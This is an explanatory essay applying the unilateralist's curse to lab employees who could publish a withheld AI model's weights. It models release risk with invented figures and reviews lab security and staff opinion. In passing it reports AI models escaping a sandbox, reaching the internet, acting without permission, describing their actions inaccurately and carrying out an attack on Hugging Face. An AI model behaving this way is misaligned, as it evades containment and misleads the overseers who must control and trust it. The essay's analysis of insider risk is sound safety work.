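# The unilateralist's curse and AI staff who could release a withheld model

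## Withheld models, staff access and the unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people could each take a step that would affect everybody. Even if each of them would take it only if they honestly believed it would do more good than harm, the step happens more often than it should, because the person with the most favourable opinion of it decides for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) and illustrated it with dangerous research, geoengineering and leaked documents.

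An AI company that has trained a model and decided to withhold it may be in the same position. Management makes that decision, but any employee who can access the model's files may be able to undo it.

### Weights, and why a release is final

A trained model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. These numbers are set during training, which is long and expensive. A computer then combines the weights with what a user types to calculate a reply. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

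Most customers of the big AI companies don't have access to the model's weights. They send requests to the company's servers, which lets the company block dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off. Someone with a private copy of the weights bypasses these controls and can also train the model further, for instance so that it refuses less often.

In the sense that matters for the curse, a release makes a model's weights public, with or without the developer's permission. Newspapers usually use "release" to mean that a company has opened a model to customers through its servers, which is better called a launch. If an employee published the weights of a model after the company had cancelled its launch, the public would get far more than the launch would have given it.

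Nobody can recall a model once a copy is public. The developer can ask websites to remove the file and can sue the person who uploaded it, but there is no register of who has downloaded it, and the developer cannot inspect every private disk. The harm has limits, because the copy will lose some of its importance as better models arrive and few individuals own the hardware to run a very large model. Still, someone who fails to publish today can do so later, while publication cannot be undone. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is sharper for irreversible actions but also affects reversible ones, since undoing them takes effort.

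### Models and training runs that labs held back in 2026

A withheld model is a trained model that its developer has decided not to release, either temporarily or permanently. Strictly, this includes every model whose weights a company keeps private, even if it sells access to the model. The hard cases are models that the company has decided not to launch in any form. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training or releasing models, by one or more labs. A pause in training bears on the curse quite differently from a pause in release, because a model that hasn't been trained has no weights to publish. Once a model has been trained and withheld, its weights exist on machines that some of the staff maintain.

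OpenAI did both within a few days in September 2026. It had already slowed its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Then on 20 September a research model in training, which should have had no internet access, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

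OpenAI had planned to launch another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Mint reports OpenAI's statement that this was not the model in the September incident. In internal tests, it sometimes continued projects without asking permission and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch the model, which fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In this case, training was complete and the weights existed.

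Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced a similar pair of measures on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general launch of new advanced models and delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had kept launching models in recent months, including updates to its top lines, so the pause is narrower than it sounds. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models.

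Outsiders can't easily check how much a company gives up by such a delay. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the relevant passage of the essay, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. The answer matters little for the unilateralist's curse, which depends on whether powerful finished models exist that the public does not have. The reporting that they do is fairly strong. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything launched. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more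 than 150 years. Unreleased models had also carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who looks at such a model can have sincere reasons both to want it released and to fear it.

### Who might disagree, and who could act on it

Mills's sources mostly lean towards caution. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safe to launch, some want the companies to keep future models for internal use only, and some want training to stop altogether. This is only partly reassuring, because the curse does not depend on majority opinion. Even if nearly everyone at a lab wants to withhold a model, one person who disagrees can still release it.

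In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. An employee could conclude that an equally capable model will soon be public whatever the lab does, so secrecy only delays public access and its benefits. The employee's futility estimate is the probability they give to such a model soon becoming public anyway. Amodei's figures only partly support this conclusion, because they concern how soon a rival will have an equally good model, and the rival may withhold its weights too.

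It is reasonable to doubt that pauses work, and Amodei holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the industry should slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used numbers to argue against stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your own lab builds quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else in the race does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The percentages are only his illustration, but even if they were exactly right, they would be a reason to keep training, not to publish the weights, which would hand the model to the builders he trusts less.

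The problem also depends on how many holders a lab has, meaning people who could make the weights public without anyone else's help. Outsiders do not know this number, and reports of loose security are poor evidence of it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, anybody at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details underlying many projects, but access to code is not access to weights. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports OpenAI's reply that its main shared code store does not contain the weights and that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, though this is the company's own account. Anthropic gave better protection for its weights as a main reason for delaying pretraining, which suggests that its management wanted a higher standard than it had,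 but does not show how many holders there are.

### How honest people release too much

The first scenario in the 2016 paper resembles the situation at an AI lab. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publishing it is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

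Nobody in this story means any harm. The scientist who spoke weighed the same considerations as the others but reached the opposite conclusion. He need not be unusually reckless, since in any group of people estimating something difficult, someone's estimate will be the highest.

A hypothetical example shows why the errors do not cancel out. Five holders each estimate the value of releasing a withheld model, on a scale where anything below zero means net harm. The true value is −10. Their estimates are −32, −21, −10, −1 and +14, which average exactly −10. Four of them do nothing, but the fifth expects a benefit and releases the model.

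If the true value is instead +10 and everyone's errors stay the same, the estimates become −12, −1, +10, +19 and +34. Two holders wrongly think the release harmful, but their mistake has no effect because any of the other three will go ahead. Colleagues can make up for someone who is too cautious but not for someone who is too eager. Each additional holder adds another chance of an estimate that is too high, so the probability of a harmful release rises with the size of the group.

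Economists know the same pattern from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field without knowing how much oil it holds. Each makes its own estimate, and the highest bidder gets the field. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has probably paid too much, and the more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated. Bostrom and colleagues find the same structure in both problems, except that a bidder wants to profit, whereas a unilateralist wants to do what is good for everyone. A company that overpays for an oil field also bears the loss itself and sees it in its own accounts, while a mistaken release mostly harms other people.

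The paper also compares the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that favours large groups. If people are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the group's average judgment gets closer to the truth as the group grows, but the highest single judgment rises further above it. Giving more capable people access to a withheld model may therefore help a lab understand the model better while also making it more likely that one of them will release it.

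In the model that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use, everyone acts for the common good, and the errors in individual estimates are random, as likely to be too high as too low. The group is still biased towards acting, because it takes only one person to act. Hiring trustworthy staff therefore does not remove the problem for a lab. Screening may keep out thieves, but it does not address the risk from a sincere and competent employee whose estimate of the value of release happens to be the highest. The paper's proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, is meant for such well-meaning people. Under it, they should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias.

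The best-known historical case in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a security elite set policy without public scrutiny. They pieced the mechanism together and published it, arguing that the benefits of undermining the secrecy outweighed the risk that they might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to acquire the bomb.

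The magazine's staff had a public-spirited argument and had considered the obvious objection, so they are a good example of the kind of person the theory describes. They also worked out the secret as outsiders, which means the people able to disclose it were never only those the four governments had trusted with it. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. The curse concerns how often a group will act when it should not, and it cannot settle whether one particular disclosure did harm. Bostrom and colleagues give a clearer example of failure in Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, when many others there could have done the same. He reportedly expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

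### Leaks that the theory does not cover

The curse concerns people who would release a model because they are convinced that releasing it is right. An employee who steals weights to sell them wants money and will not be swayed by advice about the limits of their judgment of the common good. A spy serves a government and would normally want the weights to go to that government, not the public. In the nearest recent case, NDTV reports that US authorities have charged an OpenAI engineer, who was in regular contact with a Saudi royal, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, though a charge is not a conviction. An employee who reports wrongdoing to a regulator or another authority gives evidence to a body that can check it and decide what to do, without releasing the weights.

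Some disputes fall between these types. OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of passing confidential information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three dispute the company's account and say they had been pressing for more cooperation on safety across the industry. They may well have acted partly out of conviction, but they were accused of sharing information with one outsider, not of making any weights public.

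## Working out the chance that somebody releases the model

Bostrom and colleagues express their argument as a formula for the chance that at least one person takes a harmful step. Nobody has published the numbers a real lab would need for it, so the inputs below are invented and the percentages are not forecasts. They can still show which changes in a lab's situation would alter the risk a lot and which would barely affect it.

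### The formula for independent errors

Let V* be the true value of releasing the model, where a negative number means net harm. A holder cannot observe V*, so they rely on an estimate equal to V* plus some error, and release the model if the estimate is above zero. This happens when the error is more than −V*, so if V* is −1, the error must be more than +1.

Write F(x) for the probability that a holder's error is x or less. The probability that one holder rightly does nothing is then F(−V*). Suppose there are N holders and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake is no guide to another's. The probability that all of them do nothing is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N. In every other case somebody releases the model, so the chance of a wrongful release is:

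P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In the paper's main example, V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures spread: about two thirds of the errors lie within one standard deviation of the average. On this curve F(1) is 0.841, so a single holder has a 15.9% chance of wrongly releasing the model. The chance that at least one does so is 29% for two holders, 49.9% for four, 57.8% for five and 82% for ten. (The paper says the risk passes 50% with four people, but it is very slightly below.)

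Now suppose that release would be good, with V* at +1. Five holders will fail to release the model only if all five underestimate the value of release by more than 1, which happens about once in 10,000 times. When V* is −1, the same group releases the model more than half the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also gives the average result of letting everyone act on their own estimate, which is V* multiplied by P. For five holders and a V* of −1, this is −0.58, whereas a group that knew the true value would do nothing and score zero.

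The working paper also proves that P keeps rising towards 1 as N grows, because a positive number below 1 gets closer to zero each time it is multiplied by itself. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and V* is too negative for even the largest error to make release look good. The risk is then zero however many holders there are. A lab could rely on this only if it knew that none of its staff could ever be that wrong.

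The formula describes holders who act whenever their own estimate is above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to all agents as such, and holders who required a higher estimate before acting would release the model less often.

### How belief in futility changes the estimate

V* has so far been a bare number. At an AI lab, a holder's view of it may depend heavily on whether they think secrecy achieves anything. A simple way to include this is to split the value of release into three parts:

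V = b − h(1 − f)

Here b is the benefit of release, h is the harm it would do if no equally capable model were about to become public, and f, the futility estimate, is the probability that such a model will soon become public. The harm counts only to the extent that the release causes it, so the holder is responsible for all of h if f is 0 and none of it if f is 1, because the harm would then happen anyway.

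Suppose b is 1 and h is 10, in whatever units the holder uses to compare good and harm, and a well-informed, unbiased person would put f at 0.7. Then V* is 1 − 10 × 0.3, or −2, and release is clearly a mistake. Release breaks even when f equals 1 − b/h, which is 0.9 here, so it looks beneficial to any holder whose futility estimate is above 0.9.

If the holders' estimates of f follow a bell curve around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2.3% of holders will have estimates above 0.9, which is two standard deviations above the average. The chance that at least one holder is convinced is 21% for 10 holders, about 50% for 30, 68% for 50 and 90% for 100. This calculation uses the paper's formula. Because h is 10, an error of 0.1 in f changes the estimated value of release by 1, so the case is equivalent to a V* of −2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

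A convinced holder may agree with every colleague about the benefits and the dangers, and differ only on how likely it is that a comparable model will soon be public, putting it at 91% when the others' average estimate is 70%.

The formula suggests that a much more dangerous model could still be released, even though everyone would see how much harm it could do. If h is 20, the break-even point rises to 0.95 and the risk with 100 holders falls from 90% to 46%. If h is 100, V* is −29, yet the risk is still about 17%, because anyone with a futility estimate above 0.99 thinks that nearly all the harm will happen regardless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result, which it calls the cancellation effect, in a model of companies or countries racing to build advanced AI. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a racer's decision to deploy first, because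 the racer expects to suffer the same catastrophe if a rival deploys instead. A planner acting for everybody would still take that size into account. The paper links the unilateralist's curse to a different result, that the racers who fear catastrophe most race fastest. That result requires each racer to think itself safer than its rivals, whereas the curse requires only random error.

The formula shows a weakness in the futility argument, which discounts the harm of a release but not the benefit. If an equally capable model will soon be public anyway, the public will soon have most of the benefits too, and the release only brings them forward. If futility cancelled the benefit and the harm equally, the value of release would be (b − h)(1 − f), which is negative for every f below 1 when b is 1 and h is 10. A strong belief in futility would then make the release seem less important, but never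 good. To justify a release on these grounds, a holder needs to name a benefit that remains even if a rival publishes next month. Access during the intervening weeks might be one, but those weeks also bring some harm that would not otherwise have happened. If half of b survives in this way, the break-even point rises to about 0.95 and the risk with 100 holders falls to 49%. The basic example keeps all of b, so it describes holders who have not made this correction.

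### Why the highest estimate decides

The average futility estimate in the example stays at 0.7 however many people hold the weights. The highest one does not. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a short formula for the expected largest of N values from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average:

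(0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4

where ln is the natural logarithm. It gives about 1.5 for 10 holders, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that no exact general formula exists, and warns against a popular shortcut, the square root of 2 ln N, which is far too high for small groups. For 10 people the shortcut gives 2.1.

Multiplying these figures by the spread of the estimates and adding the average gives the typical highest futility estimate in each group. Among 10 holders it is around 0.85, which is short of the 0.9 needed to justify release. Among 100 it is around 0.95, which is why the risk rises so steeply between 10 and 100 holders. For 1,000 holders the sum comes to 1.02, which is impossible for a probability, so the bell curve no longer fits at that extreme. This error doesn't affect the result here, because anyone with an estimate that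 high has already passed 0.9.

The highest estimate grows slowly with the number of holders, though. Going from 100 holders to 1,000 raises it by only about 0.7 standard deviations. A lab that cut its holders from 1,000 to 100 would still expect its most convinced person to be past the break-even point. If that person acts on the estimate, the cut lowers the risk of release only from near certainty to 90%. Cutting from 100 to 10 lowers it to 21%.

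This estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where there is the least data. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* uses human height as a warning. Heights follow a bell curve closely up to two or three standard deviations from the average, but the tallest people are taller than the curve predicts. Opinions about AI may well follow the same pattern, since a few people may hold views that differ from everyone else's by more than ordinary error would explain.

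The shape of the distribution matters more when the break-even point is further from the average. A Laplace distribution can have the same average and standard deviation as a bell curve but puts more people at the extremes. If the break-even point is two standard deviations from the average, the risk with 100 holders is 90% with a bell curve and 95% with a Laplace distribution. If the true f were 0.6, the break-even point would be three standard deviations away, and the risks would be 13% and 51%. A low risk calculated from a bell curve is therefore less reliable than a high one.

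The holders' estimates may also be biased in one direction. If holders put f at 0.75 on average when 0.7 is right, the risk with 10 holders rises from 21% to 50%. If they average 0.65, it falls to 6%. The working paper treats this bias as a separate problem, since it could lead even a single holder to the wrong decision. It adds that a bias towards caution does not remove the curse, because the risk still grows with the number of holders as long as some of them can be wrong enough to act.

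### When holders make the same mistake

People who work in the same building, read the same internal briefings and talk to one another do not make independent errors. If management misjudges how far rivals lag behind, its estimate will mislead many holders in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note that real people are likely to have overlapping information, and that including it would make their calculation far more complex.

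The calculation is manageable for bell-curve errors if each error is split into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one individual, as *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) does in a proof. Suppose the two parts contribute equally to the variance (the standard deviation squared). Each holder's futility estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each holder still has a 2.3% chance of being convinced, but the chance that at least one of 100 holders is convinced falls from 90% to 38%.

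A rough calculation shows where the 38% comes from. The individual parts now have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the largest of 100 will be about 0.18. The most convinced holder needs a total error of 0.2 to get from 0.7 to 0.9, so the shared part has to supply the remaining 0.02 or so, which it does a little less than half the time.

When errors are partly shared, adding holders also reduces the chance that nobody is convinced by a much smaller factor. That chance falls from 62% with 100 holders to 35% with 1,000, whereas with independent errors it would fall from 10% to about one in ten billion. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026), a mathematical paper on credit risk, proves the general pattern that when bell-curve errors are partly shared, the chance that everyone stays below a threshold shrinks roughly as a power of the group's size. With independent errors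 it shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

The 38% assumes that shared error replaces half of the individual error. A lab should check this assumption before relying on the figure, because shared error may instead add to individual error. Suppose the holders' individual errors keep their full spread of 0.1 and the lab adds an equally large shared error, for instance through a badly mistaken briefing. The risk with 100 holders is then 68%, still below 90%, but with 10 holders it is 34%, up from the original 21%. In a small group, the extra error raises the risk by more than having fewer independent opinions lowers it.

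Shared error also makes convinced holders cluster. Among 100 holders, an average of 2.3 are convinced whether or not their errors are shared. But when at least one holder is convinced, the average number convinced is about 2.5 if errors are independent and about six if half the variance is shared. A holder whose view is shared by several colleagues may therefore be making the same mistake as they are.

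### Convinced holders who would not act

The basic formula assumes that anyone who thinks release would be good will release the model. But most would probably do nothing. They could lose their jobs and face prosecution, and many would feel bound by their promise to the company even if they disagreed with the decision to withhold the model.

The chance that a given holder releases the model is the chance that the holder is convinced multiplied by the chance that a convinced holder would act. If only 1% of convinced holders would act, the chance for each holder falls from 2.3% to 0.023%. With 100 holders, the risk of a release drops from 90% to about 2%, and with 1,000 holders it is 20%. The calculation treats willingness to act as unrelated to how strongly someone is convinced. If the most certain people are also the most willing, a 1% average across all convinced holders already accounts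 for this, but 1% would be too low for a group whose members were all close to certain.

The best available comparison comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar calculation to estimate how long a secret could last if any one of the people involved could expose it. He estimated the chance of a leak per person per year from three secrets that came out. The rate was about 4 in a million for both Edward Snowden's disclosure of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. It was 245 in a million, about 60 times as high, for the exposure of unsound forensic work at the FBI. By Grimes's formula, the risk of a leak among 1,000 people over one year is between 0.4% and about 20% at these rates.

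The true range could be wider still. Grimes chose high headcounts to get low rates. For the surveillance case, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, though he thought far fewer knew of the programme. He could also only study secrets that came out, which pushes the rates up. His figures include accidental leaks too, and the people who spoke out deliberately were exposing what they saw as wrongdoing. An employee might be readier to do that than to publish a dangerous model, or might find it easier to copy a few documents than a very large file. The invented 1% gives 228 in a million for each holder, close to Grimes's highest rate, so it is probably not an absurdly low choice, but his work is not enough to confirm it.

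Unlike the original formula, Grimes's model accounts for time. Bostrom and colleagues describe a single decision, but a lab may withhold a model for months, during which new staff gain access and existing holders change their minds. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) points out that his first formula works only if the number of people stays constant. When it changes, one has to add up the risk over the whole period, as he does in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). For a withheld model, every new holder brings a new estimate. An existing holder who reconsiders brings only a partly new one, because most of their original reasons and mistakes remain. If 10 holders each made three completely fresh estimates, the risk would be the same as with 30 holders, about 50%.

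### Which input matters most

The table applies each change separately to the example in which b is 1, h is 10 and the true f is 0.7.

| Assumption | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, every convinced holder acts | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Half the error variance is shared | 13% | 38% | 65% |
| Holders put f at 0.75 on average | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
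| Standard deviation of f is 0.05, not 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1% of convinced holders act | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |

For a given percentage change, the spread of the estimates has the largest effect on the risk. Halving the spread moves the break-even point from two standard deviations away to four, and the risk with 100 holders falls from 90% to 0.3%. A lab could get a fair idea of the spread by asking its staff anonymously how soon they expect an equally capable model to be public. It could also count its holders, at least in principle.

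Willingness to act is much harder to measure, because someone who would release a model has good reason not to say so, and someone who says they would may only be expressing anger. Anywhere from one in 10 to one in 10,000 convinced holders might plausibly act. With 100 holders, that range alone changes the risk from 20% to 0.02%. This uncertainty is the main reason not to trust any single figure for a real lab.

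A lab can still reduce the risk without knowing what share of convinced holders would release the model. If that share is small, halving the number of holders almost exactly halves the risk, whatever the exact share. If every convinced holder would release it, cutting the number of holders from 100 to 50 would only reduce the risk from 90% to 68%.

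## Checking whether the assumptions hold at an AI lab

The formula is useful only for a lab that resembles the situation it describes. That depends on whether anyone there could release the weights alone, whether that person would be acting for the common good, what staff believe about pauses, how independent their errors are, and whether the argument for futility is sound. The first of these matters most, but the evidence on it from 2025 and 2026 is the weakest.

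### Whether one person could release the weights alone

No lab appears to have published how many people could release a withheld model, and the law does little to make labs do so. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, California's SB 53 was the only state AI safety law in force in July 2026. It requires the largest developers to report regularly to a state office on the risks of using their own models internally. But the reports are private, and the law sets no minimum standard for what they contain.

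Most of the public evidence of loose access concerns code and documents. Besides the shared code store, NDTV's sources describe research documentation that OpenAI kept on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service, where a determined person might find crucial details. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Weights are easier to guard because, as the American research institute RAND points out, a company can centralise them on secured servers, whereas its research insights also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. A lab's ideas could therefore leak constantly even if hardly anyone could release its weights. Those leaks might still help a rival build an equally capable model sooner, which would strengthen the futility argument.

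People can also use a model without having its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks but that nobody took any weights, so using the model did not make any of them able to release it.

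There is less evidence about the weights themselves. RAND grades security from 1 to 5, and level 3 includes protection against insiders. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading labs are just finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps doing some of level 4. The speaker notes that no lab states its level publicly.

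Anthropic has said more than most labs about which people it can stop from taking its models. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Anthropic claimed protection against unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated ones, in two of its 2026 risk reports. In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it. If the 2026 reports use the term in the same way, the claim excludes nearly everyone who could be a holder. Anthropic still has some defences against these people. In May 2025 it listed two-party authorization among its protections for weights, and there would be no holders if this covered every route to the weights. The company expected the first version of these protections to be imperfect.

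The number of holders has probably fallen since then, at least at OpenAI. In 2025 the company confirmed that it had laid off members of a team that protected its weights and other secrets, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, but it has since tightened security. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described reducing "standing privileges", permissions that an account has all the time, in the company's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* added that the company was "further controlling access to model weights". OpenAI also encrypted the unreleased model involved in the attack and, for a time at least, cut researchers off from it.

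A withheld model may have fewer holders than a launched one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that a model used only inside a company would be no easier for outsiders to steal than a launched one, and possibly harder. This is plausibly because a model without customers can run on fewer machines, which would also need fewer staff to look after them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is reassuring about how often insiders act, but it is little evidence of how many could, because a lab where 500 people could release the weights but never would has the same record as a lab where nobody could.

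### Conviction, spying and poaching

The best-documented insider cases at AI companies involve foreign governments or job offers. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee accused of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In the OpenAI recording device case, NDTV reports that the Saudi royal had tried to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to work out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

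Neither man was accused of publishing anything. Spies and thieves increase the risk that the weights leave the lab, but add much less to the risk of a release, since publishing the weights would destroy the advantage of having a secret copy. The formula leaves out spies and thieves, so a lab has to assess the risk of theft separately.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) names financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology as ways an insider might be compromised. Only ideology could describe someone who holds the model and sincerely thinks the public should have it, and it could equally describe loyalty to a foreign state. The paper also says that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities.

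Many people at the labs have strong convictions, but they have mostly used them to argue for caution. A New York Times report carried by DT Next describes two OpenAI employees who emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who publicly criticised a pro-AI political group. OpenAI's president then dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

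These cases bear on the willingness to act, which was the hardest input to estimate. Some employees will risk their jobs for a cause. The OpenAI workers who spoke to the Times did so without authorization, and OpenAI fired three people in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. But talking to a reporter is a much smaller step than publishing a model, and someone who wants more caution has little reason to publish one. The public record probably understates how many staff want models launched quickly, because until a lab pauses, its ordinary plans already suit them and they have nothing to protest.

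### What staff believe about a pause

The largest statement of staff opinion is "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

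They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. So although the statement is good evidence that many staff take the danger seriously, it is only weak evidence that they would support a lab's decision to withhold a particular model.

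The number of signatures also doesn't show what percentage of staff support a slowdown, without knowing how many people had the chance to sign and why the others didn't. There appears to be no published survey of a representative sample of lab staff about pauses. Management's attitude may also have affected who signed. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander welcomed the statement partly because it let everyone at these companies know that supporting a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved". Knowing that could make it easier for others to sign later. He also put the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the statement at about 30%, though he was only assessing a rumour.

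Even a perfect survey would be of limited use if it reported only an average, because 1,200 signatures don't rule out that someone who could release the model thinks slowing down is foolish.

The statement also includes a premise that could make a holder more willing to release a model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the signatories acknowledge that competition makes it difficult for one company or country to slow down alone. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, makes the stronger claim that everyone thinks a unilateral stop "won't actually achieve anything", because competitors will build and release the dangerous systems anyway. Someone could sign in the hope of an international agreement and still believe that their own lab's secrecy is pointless until there is one.

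There is no sign of an organised staff group that opposes slowing down. The nearest equivalent is a July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but it was signed by more than 50 companies, not by staff. The companies did not argue that every model should be open, and the Center for AI Safety quotes their support for "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". The letter therefore gives little support to an employee who wants to publish a withheld frontier model.

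Some of Mills's two dozen or so sources think researchers can find a way to control the strongest models, while others doubt it and want companies to stop training new ones. People who talk to a journalist about danger are not a random sample, but their disagreement is useful evidence because the curse depends on the spread of opinion as well as its average.

### Whether their errors are independent

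Staff members' judgments are almost certainly not independent, and shared briefings are only one reason. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a fairly open research culture, and that openness helps arguments spread among staff. The pacing statement suggests that opinions also spread between companies, since people at four rival firms signed it within days of the Hugging Face disclosure.

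Hiring probably makes staff more alike as well. Someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI is unlikely to apply to a company that builds it. People who join because they care about safety may have accepted the argument that others will build it anyway, so careful people should be among the builders. They could easily apply the same reasoning to the weights of a withheld model. Departures may have a similar effect, because when someone like Coxon leaves, the remaining staff are on average a little less worried. All this is inference, since nobody has measured how hiring and departures affect futility estimates.

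Financial interests mostly discourage staff from releasing a model's weights themselves. Curi reports pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, with favourable terms on when they receive the money. Someone whose wealth depends on the company would lose a lot if its best model became free to download. They might still want the company to launch the model, since that would bring in revenue, so equity gives staff a reason to dislike a pause but a stronger reason not to break it by publishing the weights.

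The risk in a large group is lower when the holders' errors are partly shared. In the earlier example with 100 holders, it fell from 90% to 38%. That calculation assumed that the holders were right on average. If they also overestimate futility, putting f at 0.75 on average when the correct value is 0.7, the risk rises from 38% to 64%. So a lab should not be reassured by similar views among its staff until it knows what those views are.

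Staff do not agree on everything. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems behave as intended), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Mills found that others consider the problem fixable. When people disagree this widely on a basic question, it would be rash to assume that shared error accounts for nearly all the variation. The example's figure of one half could be too high or too low.

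### How good the case for futility is

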